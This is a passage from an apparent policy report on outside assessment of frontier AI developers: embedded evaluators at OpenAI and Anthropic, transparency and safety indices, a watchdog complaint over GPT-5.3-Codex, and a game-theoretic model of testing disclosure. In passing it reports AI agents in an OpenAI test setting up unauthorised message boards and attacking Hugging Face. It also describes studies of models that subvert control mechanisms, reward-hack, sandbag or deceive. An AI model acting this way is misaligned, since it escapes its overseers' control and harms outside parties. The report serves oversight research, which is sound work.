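| Redaction | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Confidential information | Non-public information; no published results on models used only internally | Confidential information |
| Describing limits | Yes, including refusals to confirm what staff said | May disclose major redactions | Yes, including every request for access and the answer | May disclose major redactions |
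| Payment and conflicts | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | No payment; free access to models | No payment; OpenAI supplies computing, devices and workspace | Reportedly turned down a takeover by OpenAI |

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has the most ambitious task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the goal as finding out whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did.

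How strong the evidence is for the claim about internal use depends heavily on how many records Apollo sees and who picks them. Suppose Apollo read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempts. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or up to 1,000 attempts in a million transcripts. If OpenAI chose the 3,000, that limit would not hold. Apollo would also have to be sure it would recognise an attempt when it read one.

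METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. OpenAI chose the run and agrees to what METR can access, but METR sets its own priorities within those limits. The two have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Under the terms described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If OpenAI's tests worked well on a released model but missed deception by an internal one, the public report could cover only the success. Transluce could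 say that the restriction had affected its conclusions, but probably not how.

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. If OpenAI's executives don't resolve a dispute about access, Transluce can take it to the committee. The committee has authority over the company, so showing it evidence that the public can't see is valuable, provided it is willing to act on that evidence.

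Goodfire works on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for the work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker form of outside scrutiny than the other three agreements because it is not mainly meant to inform the public.

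### When an employee tells an assessor something

Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this *attestation*) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was off for a week during training. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or look for the gap in the monitoring records if it has access to them. If OpenAI refused and Apollo could not access the records, Apollo could tell readers that it had asked for an attestation and not received one, but it could not tell them about the monitor.

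There is a decent case for the rule. Employees make mistakes, repeat rumours and talk about projects they know only slightly. The company may also have to answer for a formal statement that proves false. Evaluators should look for corroboration in any case.

An assessor may have to reveal what it has heard to get permission to publish it. Only a few people may know about the monitor, so a request for attestation could identify the engineer even if Apollo never named them. If an employee approaches Apollo without OpenAI's prior approval, Apollo must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee with unwelcome information therefore has no private way to raise it with Apollo, and the October dismissals will not have made employees more willing to speak up.

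The rule could have changed earlier findings. The Hugging Face investigators learned from OpenAI's researchers about unauthorised message boards that predated the attack. Under Apollo's terms, they would have needed OpenAI's attestation, or separate evidence, to publish this. When a company refuses to attest to a claim, the assessor could be allowed to report its substance to the board's safety committee without naming the source. This would remove some of the company's control while keeping unconfirmed claims out of the public report.

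### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

Critics quickly compared the November terms with "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four groups seemed really able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Korbak, by then a former employee, called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly.

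The omission of Slack matters because internal messages are more likely than formal documents, which record what a company decided, to show who objected, which result surprised people and what they left out of the final version. An outsider who wants to understand the reasoning behind a decision would learn a lot from them. Messages also contain gossip and personal information, so a company could reasonably limit access to certain channels or let assessors search only for particular topics.

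Mother Jones objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each group and, in many cases, approve the members of each group's team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, which gives readers a reason for caution, but one of the magazine's points comes from a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. METR had written that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

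OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Both statements can be true without OpenAI having fulfilled the pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not met Altman's commitment, but credits the company for inviting good assessors without being forced to. OpenAI said the assessments supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that calls for less than Altman promised.

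Limited access can be enough to answer a narrow question. Transluce, for example, can find flaws in a test without reading the company's messages. Restrictions do more harm when the assessor does not yet know what the problem is. The Hugging Face investigators could correct some basic mistakes only because OpenAI gave them more transcripts. Transluce can also request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

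### Money, friendship and independence

Payment is the most obvious threat to an assessor's independence. In 2025 OpenAI said that it offered to pay all its outside assessors, that some declined, and that payment never depended on the result. But an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please the company.

METR and Transluce avoid this problem by taking no fee. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and *tokens*, the units in which companies bill for the use of their models. METR would lose this valuable support if the companies stopped cooperating, but not all its work depends on them. It has tested several models, including DeepSeek's, without the developer's involvement.

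Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic is paying it directly for the first phase of its work, which includes simulated attacks and tests of alignment and safeguards. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, so the arrangement appears to fail the condition on commercial ties in the evaluators' open letter. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Accenture is probably large enough to survive losing any one client, and in that limited sense it depends less on Anthropic than a small nonprofit might, but it has an obvious interest in keeping a business partner happy.

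Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal supports Goodfire's claim to independence, but if a later offer remained possible, its owners could gain a great deal from a good relationship with OpenAI, which Goodfire is assessing.

Some critics doubt METR's independence for reasons unrelated to money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who argue that METR is too close to Anthropic because the company has ties to the AI safety movement, from which METR came. METR has shown that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, since it found that the company had understated how much its research had accelerated. This does less to address the critics' broader worry about closeness, because people from the same movement may share assumptions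 about which dangers matter and overlook the same ones. Bringing in assessors with other backgrounds would help more than METR repeating that it takes no money.

### How much like a bank examiner?

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators put people where they can notice dangerous behaviour early.

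The comparison with bank examiners works best for access. Examiners can follow a bank's decisions over time instead of receiving a finished file, and METR's team at Anthropic should be able to do something similar. A team that stays for months can ask why a test was dropped from the plan or whether the staff expected a different result. Transluce will have less opportunity to do this in its six weeks.

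Bank examiners have authority that these evaluators lack. A bank can't pick its examiners, refuse to admit them or end their examination early, and the regulator can demand records and order the bank to change its behaviour. Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators, wrote the terms with them and could decline to renew the arrangement. If METR concluded that a training run was too dangerous to continue, it could warn Anthropic and perhaps the public, but it could not stop the run.

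Funding is a less obvious difference. US banks pay for some of their own supervision, through fees that they can't withhold from an examiner whose findings they dislike. Payment by the inspected company is therefore less of a problem when the company can't choose the inspector or set the fee. Anthropic thinks governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for embedded evaluation, which would be a step in this direction.

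AI evaluators have more freedom to publish than bank examiners do. Examiners usually keep their findings about individual banks confidential because a warning could start a run on deposits, and they can rely on legal powers instead of public pressure. AI evaluators have no such powers and get most of their leverage from publicity, so the right to publish matters more to them.

### A scale for outside assurance

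Miles Brundage, lead author of the 2020 call for verifiable claims, and a new group of co-authors propose rigorous checks on developers' safety and security claims in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). They define four *AI Assurance Levels*. An audit at the lowest level is limited in time and covers particular systems. At the highest level, auditors verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them.

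The arrangements at OpenAI probably belong near the bottom of this scale. Transluce will have six weeks with selected tests, and METR will begin with one training run. Apollo has longer and is asking broader questions, but OpenAI selects much of what Apollo sees. METR's arrangement at Anthropic ranks higher because its team has broad access and can report on the company's practices as well as its models. SecureBio's review of a single chapter would be near the bottom, and Accenture's position depends on terms that were not yet settled when Anthropic announced the partnership.

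None of the arrangements comes close to ruling out deception by the company. To do that, an auditor would need records that the company could not secretly edit and a way to discover missing ones. The Hugging Face investigators checked for missing records on a small scale when they used messages from the agents' board to estimate how many transcripts they lacked. Auditing a whole company would require continuous checks of that kind on training, internal use and monitoring.

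### The first results

METR's study of Anthropic's research speed is the only substantial test so far of publication "without editorial control". METR finished it on 29 October, two weeks after Anthropic announced the embedded team. METR was free to publish an unwelcome conclusion, but Anthropic's redactions meant it had to ask readers to take much of the reasoning on trust.

OpenAI's assessors will need longer. If Transluce keeps to its schedule, its pilot will end in mid-January 2027. Apollo plans two reports, one on what training encourages and one on testing, internal use and detection. If its four-month period began with the announcement, it will end in mid-March.

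Apollo may already be having difficulty. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) quotes Alex Meinke, the group's head of research, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article does not say where he made the remark, so it needs confirmation from Apollo or OpenAI. If he is right, Apollo might be able to say whether that part of training encouraged subversion, but it would have little basis for judging the claim about internal use. Its agreement at least allows it to tell readers which questions it could not assess.

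## What can civil society learn from published safety documents?

Few civil society groups will get the access that METR or Apollo Research has negotiated. Most work from system cards, safety frameworks and company websites. Some use this material to score companies against the same list of questions, and others check whether companies have kept specific promises.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

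*Foundation models* are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. They include all frontier models and many smaller ones. Since 2023, university researchers have scored the companies that build them on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, gives 13 companies up to one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

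Each indicator comes with an example of an answer that would earn the point. The standard can be strict. In the *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), OpenAI got no point for stating that it prepared its training data with "rigorous filtering", because this did not reveal its methods. The example answer for that indicator lists six processing steps in order. OpenAI did get a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners could block it.

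The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven agreed. For six others, including Anthropic, the researchers collected public information. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

Companies could then challenge their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost 10 points, about a quarter of the final average. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much work its staff put into the exercise, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge.

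### A fall of 17 points

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI lost 14 points in a year, Meta lost 29 and the French company Mistral lost 37.

Part of the fall comes from changes in the indicators and the companies included, rather than from companies becoming more secretive. In 2025, 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and several became harder to satisfy. The researchers also added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

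Some of the retreat was real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. This drop is probably better evidence of a change in attitude than the average score, because it doesn't depend on which questions the researchers asked.

### Disclosure about risks and safeguards

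Five of the indicators are about risk. They cover whether the company lists the risks it considered, publishes its risk tests when it releases the model, gives outsiders the code and prompts to repeat those tests, and names the outsiders who evaluated the model (two indicators). Companies earned an average of 32% of the points for these indicators and 37% of the points for *mitigations*, the measures a developer takes to reduce risk.

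Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM let outsiders repeat its risk tests. Three companies, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, were the only ones to publish evaluations of how well their mitigations worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish more about capabilities than risks because good capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of risk could help someone sue its developer.

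IBM's full marks on risk mean that readers can find out a lot about how IBM tested its model, Granite 3.3. The index does not measure whether Granite is safer than Anthropic's Claude. Granite may well be safer, since IBM put the total cost of one small Granite 3 model at about $10 million, and a model that size is unlikely to be among the most dangerous.

One indicator covers how the people who produce training data are paid and protected, and a developer can earn the point by disclosing that it does not know. This is sensible in a transparency index because the disclosure is useful information, but the point is not evidence of good labour practices.

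### Grading safety from the outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, tries to grade safety itself. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies, with 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public material and sent the companies a survey about practices they rarely disclose, such as whistleblower protections. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence.

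The institute averages the grades and keeps the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means the experts agreed or half gave a B and half a D. This matters because some of the experts are also campaigners, including Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that lobbies for AI regulation. People with strong public views can grade fairly, but publishing the spread of grades without names would let readers see how much depended on who was on the panel.

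Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Very little had changed among the leaders since Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives the new scores. Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66, and OpenAI went from 2.31 to 2.28, which dropped it from a C+ to a C because the boundary is 2.3. The larger changes were further down, where Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

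The table covers the eight companies that appear in both indices. It shows their points for risk and mitigation in the 2025 transparency index next to three of their July 2026 safety grades. The transparency scores are for older models, so the columns describe different periods.

| Company | Risk disclosure (of 5) | Mitigation disclosure (of 5) | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
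|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 4 | B+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 3 | 4 | B- | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 1 | 2 | B- | C+ | D |
| Meta | 1 | 0 | D+ | D+ | F |
| Alibaba | 0 | 0 | D | F | F |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 1 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | 0 | 1 | D- | F | F |

The grades for *existential safety*, which covers preparations for controlling highly advanced AI, are much lower than those for information sharing. The experts thought Anthropic explained itself fairly well but was badly prepared to control such AI. Information sharing also accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, so a company can raise its overall grade somewhat by publishing more, without changing how it builds or tests anything.

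In the other areas, the experts judge more than disclosure, but they rely mostly on documents and answers that the companies wrote. OpenAI did well on risk assessment, partly because it ran a broad range of tests and worked with varied outside testers. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and the following month agents taking one of OpenAI's tests attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI researchers later said the agents' unauthorised message boards dated back to at least May, which the panel probably couldn't have known. eWEEK is right to warn that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs in use.

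### Late and missing system cards

Checking whether a company has kept a promise can be much easier than judging its tests. Sometimes an outsider only needs to know what the company promised and whether the deadline has passed.

Under the Biden administration, leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports for "all new significant model public releases". Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes two releases from spring 2025 that tested this pledge. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing information about the model's safety tests, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

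It is debatable whether either company broke its pledge. Some people argue that the pledge did not require a report on the day of release, which would mean Google kept it. A company could also decide that a particular model is not "significant". But the pledge would be of little use if a company could satisfy it by publishing a report long after millions of people had started using the model.

During those weeks, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and not yet written up the results, or had not tested it properly. The card that eventually appeared was among the more detailed of its time, according to Reed and colleagues, who graded its chemical and biological sections. This suggests Google had done a fair amount of testing, but the card came too late for anyone who had to decide in the meantime whether to rely on the model. No card for GPT-4.1 appeared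 later, so the same question about its testing remained unanswered.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing a model in breach of its own safety framework. The group runs a public dashboard called Watchtower, which tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. California had just made such frameworks legally binding, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

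GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

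OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the finding. But OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and accepted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy.

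Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. An April 2025 post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, so the Midas Project did not invent its reading for the occasion, though a short summary can easily leave out a condition.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card has evidence for both sides on autonomy. OpenAI reports that the model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, and says the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges set by the security company Irregular, which required planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. A model can also become more autonomous without reaching the level OpenAI had in mind.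 A careful outsider can find this tension but can't resolve it without knowing how the internal experts reached their judgement.

OpenAI found a rule in its framework ambiguous, chose the interpretation that required fewer safeguards, and explained that choice in a document it released with the model. The Midas Project argued that the company should have clarified the rule before the launch. This seems to be the strongest part of its complaint, because it holds even if OpenAI's interpretation is correct.

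California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the complaint has apparently led to no public enforcement action. After the complaint, OpenAI published a separate framework for its legal duties in May and said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) connects the rewrite to the Hugging Face breach and to the hacking abilities of a new model, Astra, so the complaint may have had nothing to do with it.

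When a company rewrites its framework, it also changes the standard by which outsiders will judge its next release, so Watchtower's record of policy changes is as useful as its list of alleged violations. Experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if they approached a dangerous level of capability. Anyone could have found this by comparing the old and new published documents.

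### What the documents leave out

Reading everything that companies publish takes a long time, and the 2025 transparency index took its team a year. AI can help with some of this. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for disclosures by the six companies that had not submitted reports, then compared its results with their own. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on 8. It was better at finding facts scattered across many web pages than at reading a few technical documents in depth. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so an expert still had to check its work.

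Careful reading can't make up for evidence that the documents leave out. Only two of the 13 companies released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat their capability tests. None adequately disclosed *train-test overlap*, the extent to which the test material appeared in a model's training data. A model that has memorised the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Outsiders would struggle to detect this without the training data or an account of the overlap.

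Some published tests may also be too weak to support any conclusion. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who looked at the biological tests for OpenAI's o1-preview. The analyst could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and wasn't sure that OpenAI could tell either. But OpenAI had disclosed enough for readers to see that the evidence was weak, which they could not have done for a model with no system card. A scoring system that penalised OpenAI for the weak test, but did not penalise a company that published no tests, would favour the company that disclosed less.

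Companies also decide what to leave out of documents that look complete. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI planned in April 2025 to publish a report on its safeguards with each new model. The cybersecurity section of the GPT-5.3-Codex card is a public summary of such a report. OpenAI reasonably left out details that could help attackers, but its Safety Advisory Group used the full report to decide that the safeguards were good enough, so readers of the summary can't assess everything the group saw.

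### Getting a question in before the launch

Civil society has some influence on what companies disclose. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and some set up internal procedures for preparing their reports. Protection against model theft is a more recent example. An earlier study found that, by the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised to protect their models had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their measures, and Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of those disclosures.

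This influence has limits. The five index companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. A campaign group can probably embarrass a company into publishing a missing policy more easily than it can persuade a mid-ranked company to publish its most informative evidence.

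Civil society finds it much harder to influence a decision that a company has not yet made. The scorers discuss disclosures about models already on the market. The Future of Life Institute's recommendations to each company are aimed at future practice. For example, it told OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before a model is widely used inside the company. Users can report faults and security researchers can claim rewards for finding them, but usually after release. None of the transparency index's 100 indicators covers whether civil society can question a draft risk assessment. The closest one credits a developer for having a body that reviews important issues before deployment, but that body can be an internal committee.

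Companies promised at Seoul to explain how civil society takes part in risk assessment, but neither Transformer's account of the 2025 releases nor Nolan's account of GPT-5.3-Codex mentions any consultation with outside groups before launch. Companies may consult people privately, but groups they don't invite would have no way to take part.

A company could open part of the process to public comment without revealing test results or trade secrets. Its staff could publish their interpretation of an unclear rule in its safety framework and take comments for two weeks before applying it to a model. OpenAI had time to do this, since its framework had been public for about ten months when GPT-5.3-Codex came out. The Midas Project could then have argued about long-range autonomy before launch, while OpenAI could still add the safeguards.

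## How could disclosure bring safety practices closer together, and when would that do harm?

A developer that publishes how it tested a model shows its rivals how to do the same. Suppose one company describes how it recruited biologists to mark a model's answers and how it settled disagreements among them. A rival that had relied on an AI to mark answers could adopt the method within weeks, without the two companies coordinating.

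*The iron cage revisited institutional isomorphism and collective rationality in organizational fields* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, a reprint of their 1983 paper) describes three processes that make organisations in the same field more alike. The *coercive* process works through outside pressure, often from governments, the *mimetic* process through imitation, and the *normative* process through the shared standards of a profession. Organisations tend to imitate each other when they are uncertain what to do, and nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable AI model is safe.

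Copying can only spread practices that at least one company already follows, so copying alone would not have filled the seven gaps that the STREAM researchers found in all three companies' reports.

Outsiders can add pressure by comparing companies. A developer may say that a practice is too expensive or would reveal too much, but that claim is hard to defend once a rival of similar size has adopted the practice.

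Evaluators carry methods from one company to another. When METR puts similar questions to several developers, each can learn what a careful evaluator asks without seeing a rival's confidential answers. Secrecy rules can limit this. For example, METR's embedded team at Anthropic is separated from its other staff, which makes it harder for METR to apply the team's lessons at other companies.

Standard-setters can then write down the methods that seem to work. A new developer can follow a written standard without first building a large safety team, and lawmakers can refer to it.

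Organisations may also adopt a common practice to gain legitimacy, whatever its effect on their performance, according to *Institutional Isomorphism*, Talking About Organizations' guide to DiMaggio and Powell's paper. If every serious developer has a safety framework, a company without one looks suspicious, so it will write one. The spread of frameworks is therefore weak evidence that they reduce risk.

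### When publishing changes conduct

Disclosure rules in other fields have a mixed record. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) examines eight American systems that force organisations to publish facts about their products or practices. Such a system works only if people notice the information, understand it and change their behaviour, and the organisation then notices that change and responds.

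Disclosure worked at every step with Los Angeles County's restaurant grades. Since 1997 restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist. Research cited by Fung and colleagues found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses. Customers see the grade when they are choosing where to eat.

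State rules on disclosing medical errors in hospitals did much worse. Distinguishing an error from an unavoidable complication can take an expert investigation, and often few people witnessed what happened. Most patients ignored the published reports and followed the advice of their doctors, families and friends.

Safety testing at AI companies is more like the hospital case than the restaurant one. The results are hard to interpret, few people see the work, and people are unlikely to read a system card before choosing a chatbot. Most victims of a bioweapon would also not be the developer's customers. Large businesses and governments could behave more like the diners in Los Angeles if they asked about testing before signing a contract.

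Disclosure can also change behaviour for the worse. American factories that had to report toxic pollution reduced their total releases, but some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were more toxic, and others only changed how they estimated their releases. An AI developer could likewise improve its public record by running more of the tests that outsiders count, while neglecting a more informative test that isn't counted.

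More encouragingly, companies sometimes act before anyone has reacted to their disclosures. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out. A developer that expects journalists to read its next system card may fix an embarrassing gap before publishing it, even if few customers would have noticed.

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, extended the analysis to eighteen policies and found that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. They warned that rules must keep ahead of companies' efforts to find loopholes. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a California Law Review article, is more pessimistic about persuasion and market pressure, and finds the most promise in disclosure rules that work through legal mechanisms. Most of this evidence comes from mandatory disclosure. Voluntary disclosure by AI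 companies probably has weaker effects, since a company can leave out unflattering information or stop publishing.

### Two companies choosing how hard to test

A company's rivals may read its system card more closely than its customers do. In the OpenAI paper *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that competition can push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would prefer. A company that cuts its testing may launch sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. They could all end up in much the same competitive position as before, but with riskier products.

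An example with two companies and invented numbers shows when disclosure could prevent this. Each company chooses thorough or brief testing before a launch, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival tests briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests thoroughly | 4 | 1 |
| Company tests briefly | 3 | 2 |

If one company is thorough and its rival is brief, the thorough company gets a payoff of 1, because the rival launches first and takes the customers. The rival gets 3, because it wins those customers but runs a higher risk of a damaging accident, so it would still prefer both to be thorough.

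Let *p* be the probability that the rival tests thoroughly. Thorough testing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. Brief testing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Thorough testing is worth more if *p* is above one half.

Disclosure can help by changing *p*, a company's estimate of the chance that its rival will test thoroughly. If the estimate is 40%, the company will test briefly, because brief testing is worth 2.4 and thorough testing 2.2. If the rival then offers convincing evidence that its testers will have eight weeks, the estimate might rise to 80%. Thorough testing would then be worth 3.4 and brief testing 2.8, so the company would test thoroughly.

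The same openness could do harm if it revealed that the rival's testers had only two days, because the company would then have good reason to hurry its own testing. Neither company gains by changing course alone, whether both are testing thoroughly or both are testing briefly, so openness can bring their practices together at either level.

A published score would do little to change *p*. The rival needs to know about the process before it settles its own schedule. A system card published on launch day comes too late for that launch, though it may affect what the rival expects next time.

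Suppose being first becomes more valuable, so that a company that tests briefly while its rival tests thoroughly gets 5 instead of 3. Brief testing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than thorough testing whatever the value of *p*. Even a company certain that its rival will test thoroughly does better by testing briefly. For a single launch with these payoffs, only a penalty above 1 for brief testing would change that.

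Disclosure could still help by making the penalty more likely. If a regulator catches one in ten companies that test briefly, the fine has to be more than ten times the gain from brief testing to outweigh it, but if the regulator catches half of them, a fine of more than twice the gain is enough.

Companies that launch many models can also punish each other for cutting tests. A company that cuts its testing gains 1 at that launch, but if its rival does the same at the next launch, both get 2 instead of 4. Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be easier when companies deal with each other repeatedly. A company would lose this incentive to keep testing if it expected to pull so far ahead that its rival's reaction no longer mattered.

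They also suggest that companies open up in small steps, each disclosing a little more after the others have. That way, no company has to take a large risk before it knows whether its rivals will reciprocate.

Real companies can choose among more than two levels of testing. They may also cut corners without realising it, or disagree about whether a rival has kept an agreement. Askell and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that launching first is not always an advantage. Nobody has measured the payoffs for today's AI companies, so it is unclear whether trust would be enough or they would need the threat of a penalty.

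### What rivals may tell each other

Competition law limits how far companies can agree on safety practices among themselves, because it prohibits agreements between rivals that harm customers, such as price fixing. Askell and colleagues distinguish cooperation on safety from an agreement to stop competing, since companies could all maintain an acceptable level of testing and still compete to build better products.

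In practice, an agreement on safety can also limit competition. Suppose five companies agreed not to launch a model without twelve weeks of testing. Customers would get safer models, but later, and each company would have less to fear from a faster rival. If the tests cost $20 million, the agreement would also keep out small competitors. A company that reads about a rival's method and independently decides to adopt it is probably on much safer legal ground, as is one that follows a government rule.

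The main AI companies have tried to make private exchanges lawful by limiting their scope. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members of this industry body signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

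The companies share information about flaws in models, such as ways to get round safeguards; threats, such as people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. A company that receives this information may use it only for listed safety and security purposes, which include improving evaluations, strengthening safeguards and writing internal policies.

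A private channel is a sensible place to report a trick that defeats several companies' safeguards, because publishing it would help attackers before every company had fixed the problem. The forum says that sharing led to concrete improvements at member companies in the first year, but it gives no figures or examples, so outsiders can't check the claim.

The agreement does not replace process transparency. None of its three subjects obviously covers how a company set a threshold, whether its staff disagreed, or why it decided to release a model. Civil society, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek are not part of the exchange, although the forum wants to add more developers and is exploring how to share information with governments.

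The forum also argues that taking part should not trigger a legal duty to report to regulators, because companies would then share less. They probably would, but without that duty, six companies could know about a serious weakness that no regulator had heard of.

### Safety research that stays inside the company

Companies can't copy safety research they have never seen. The 2025 forum post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts of unpublished work at three companies, based partly on conversations with current and former employees.

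Current and former OpenAI employees have given conflicting accounts of how much safety research the company publishes. Calvin French-Owen wrote in July 2025, after working there, that OpenAI doesn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said it did publish most of its work on the most extreme risks, but admitted that his experience might not be typical. Steven Adler, a former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to those risks.

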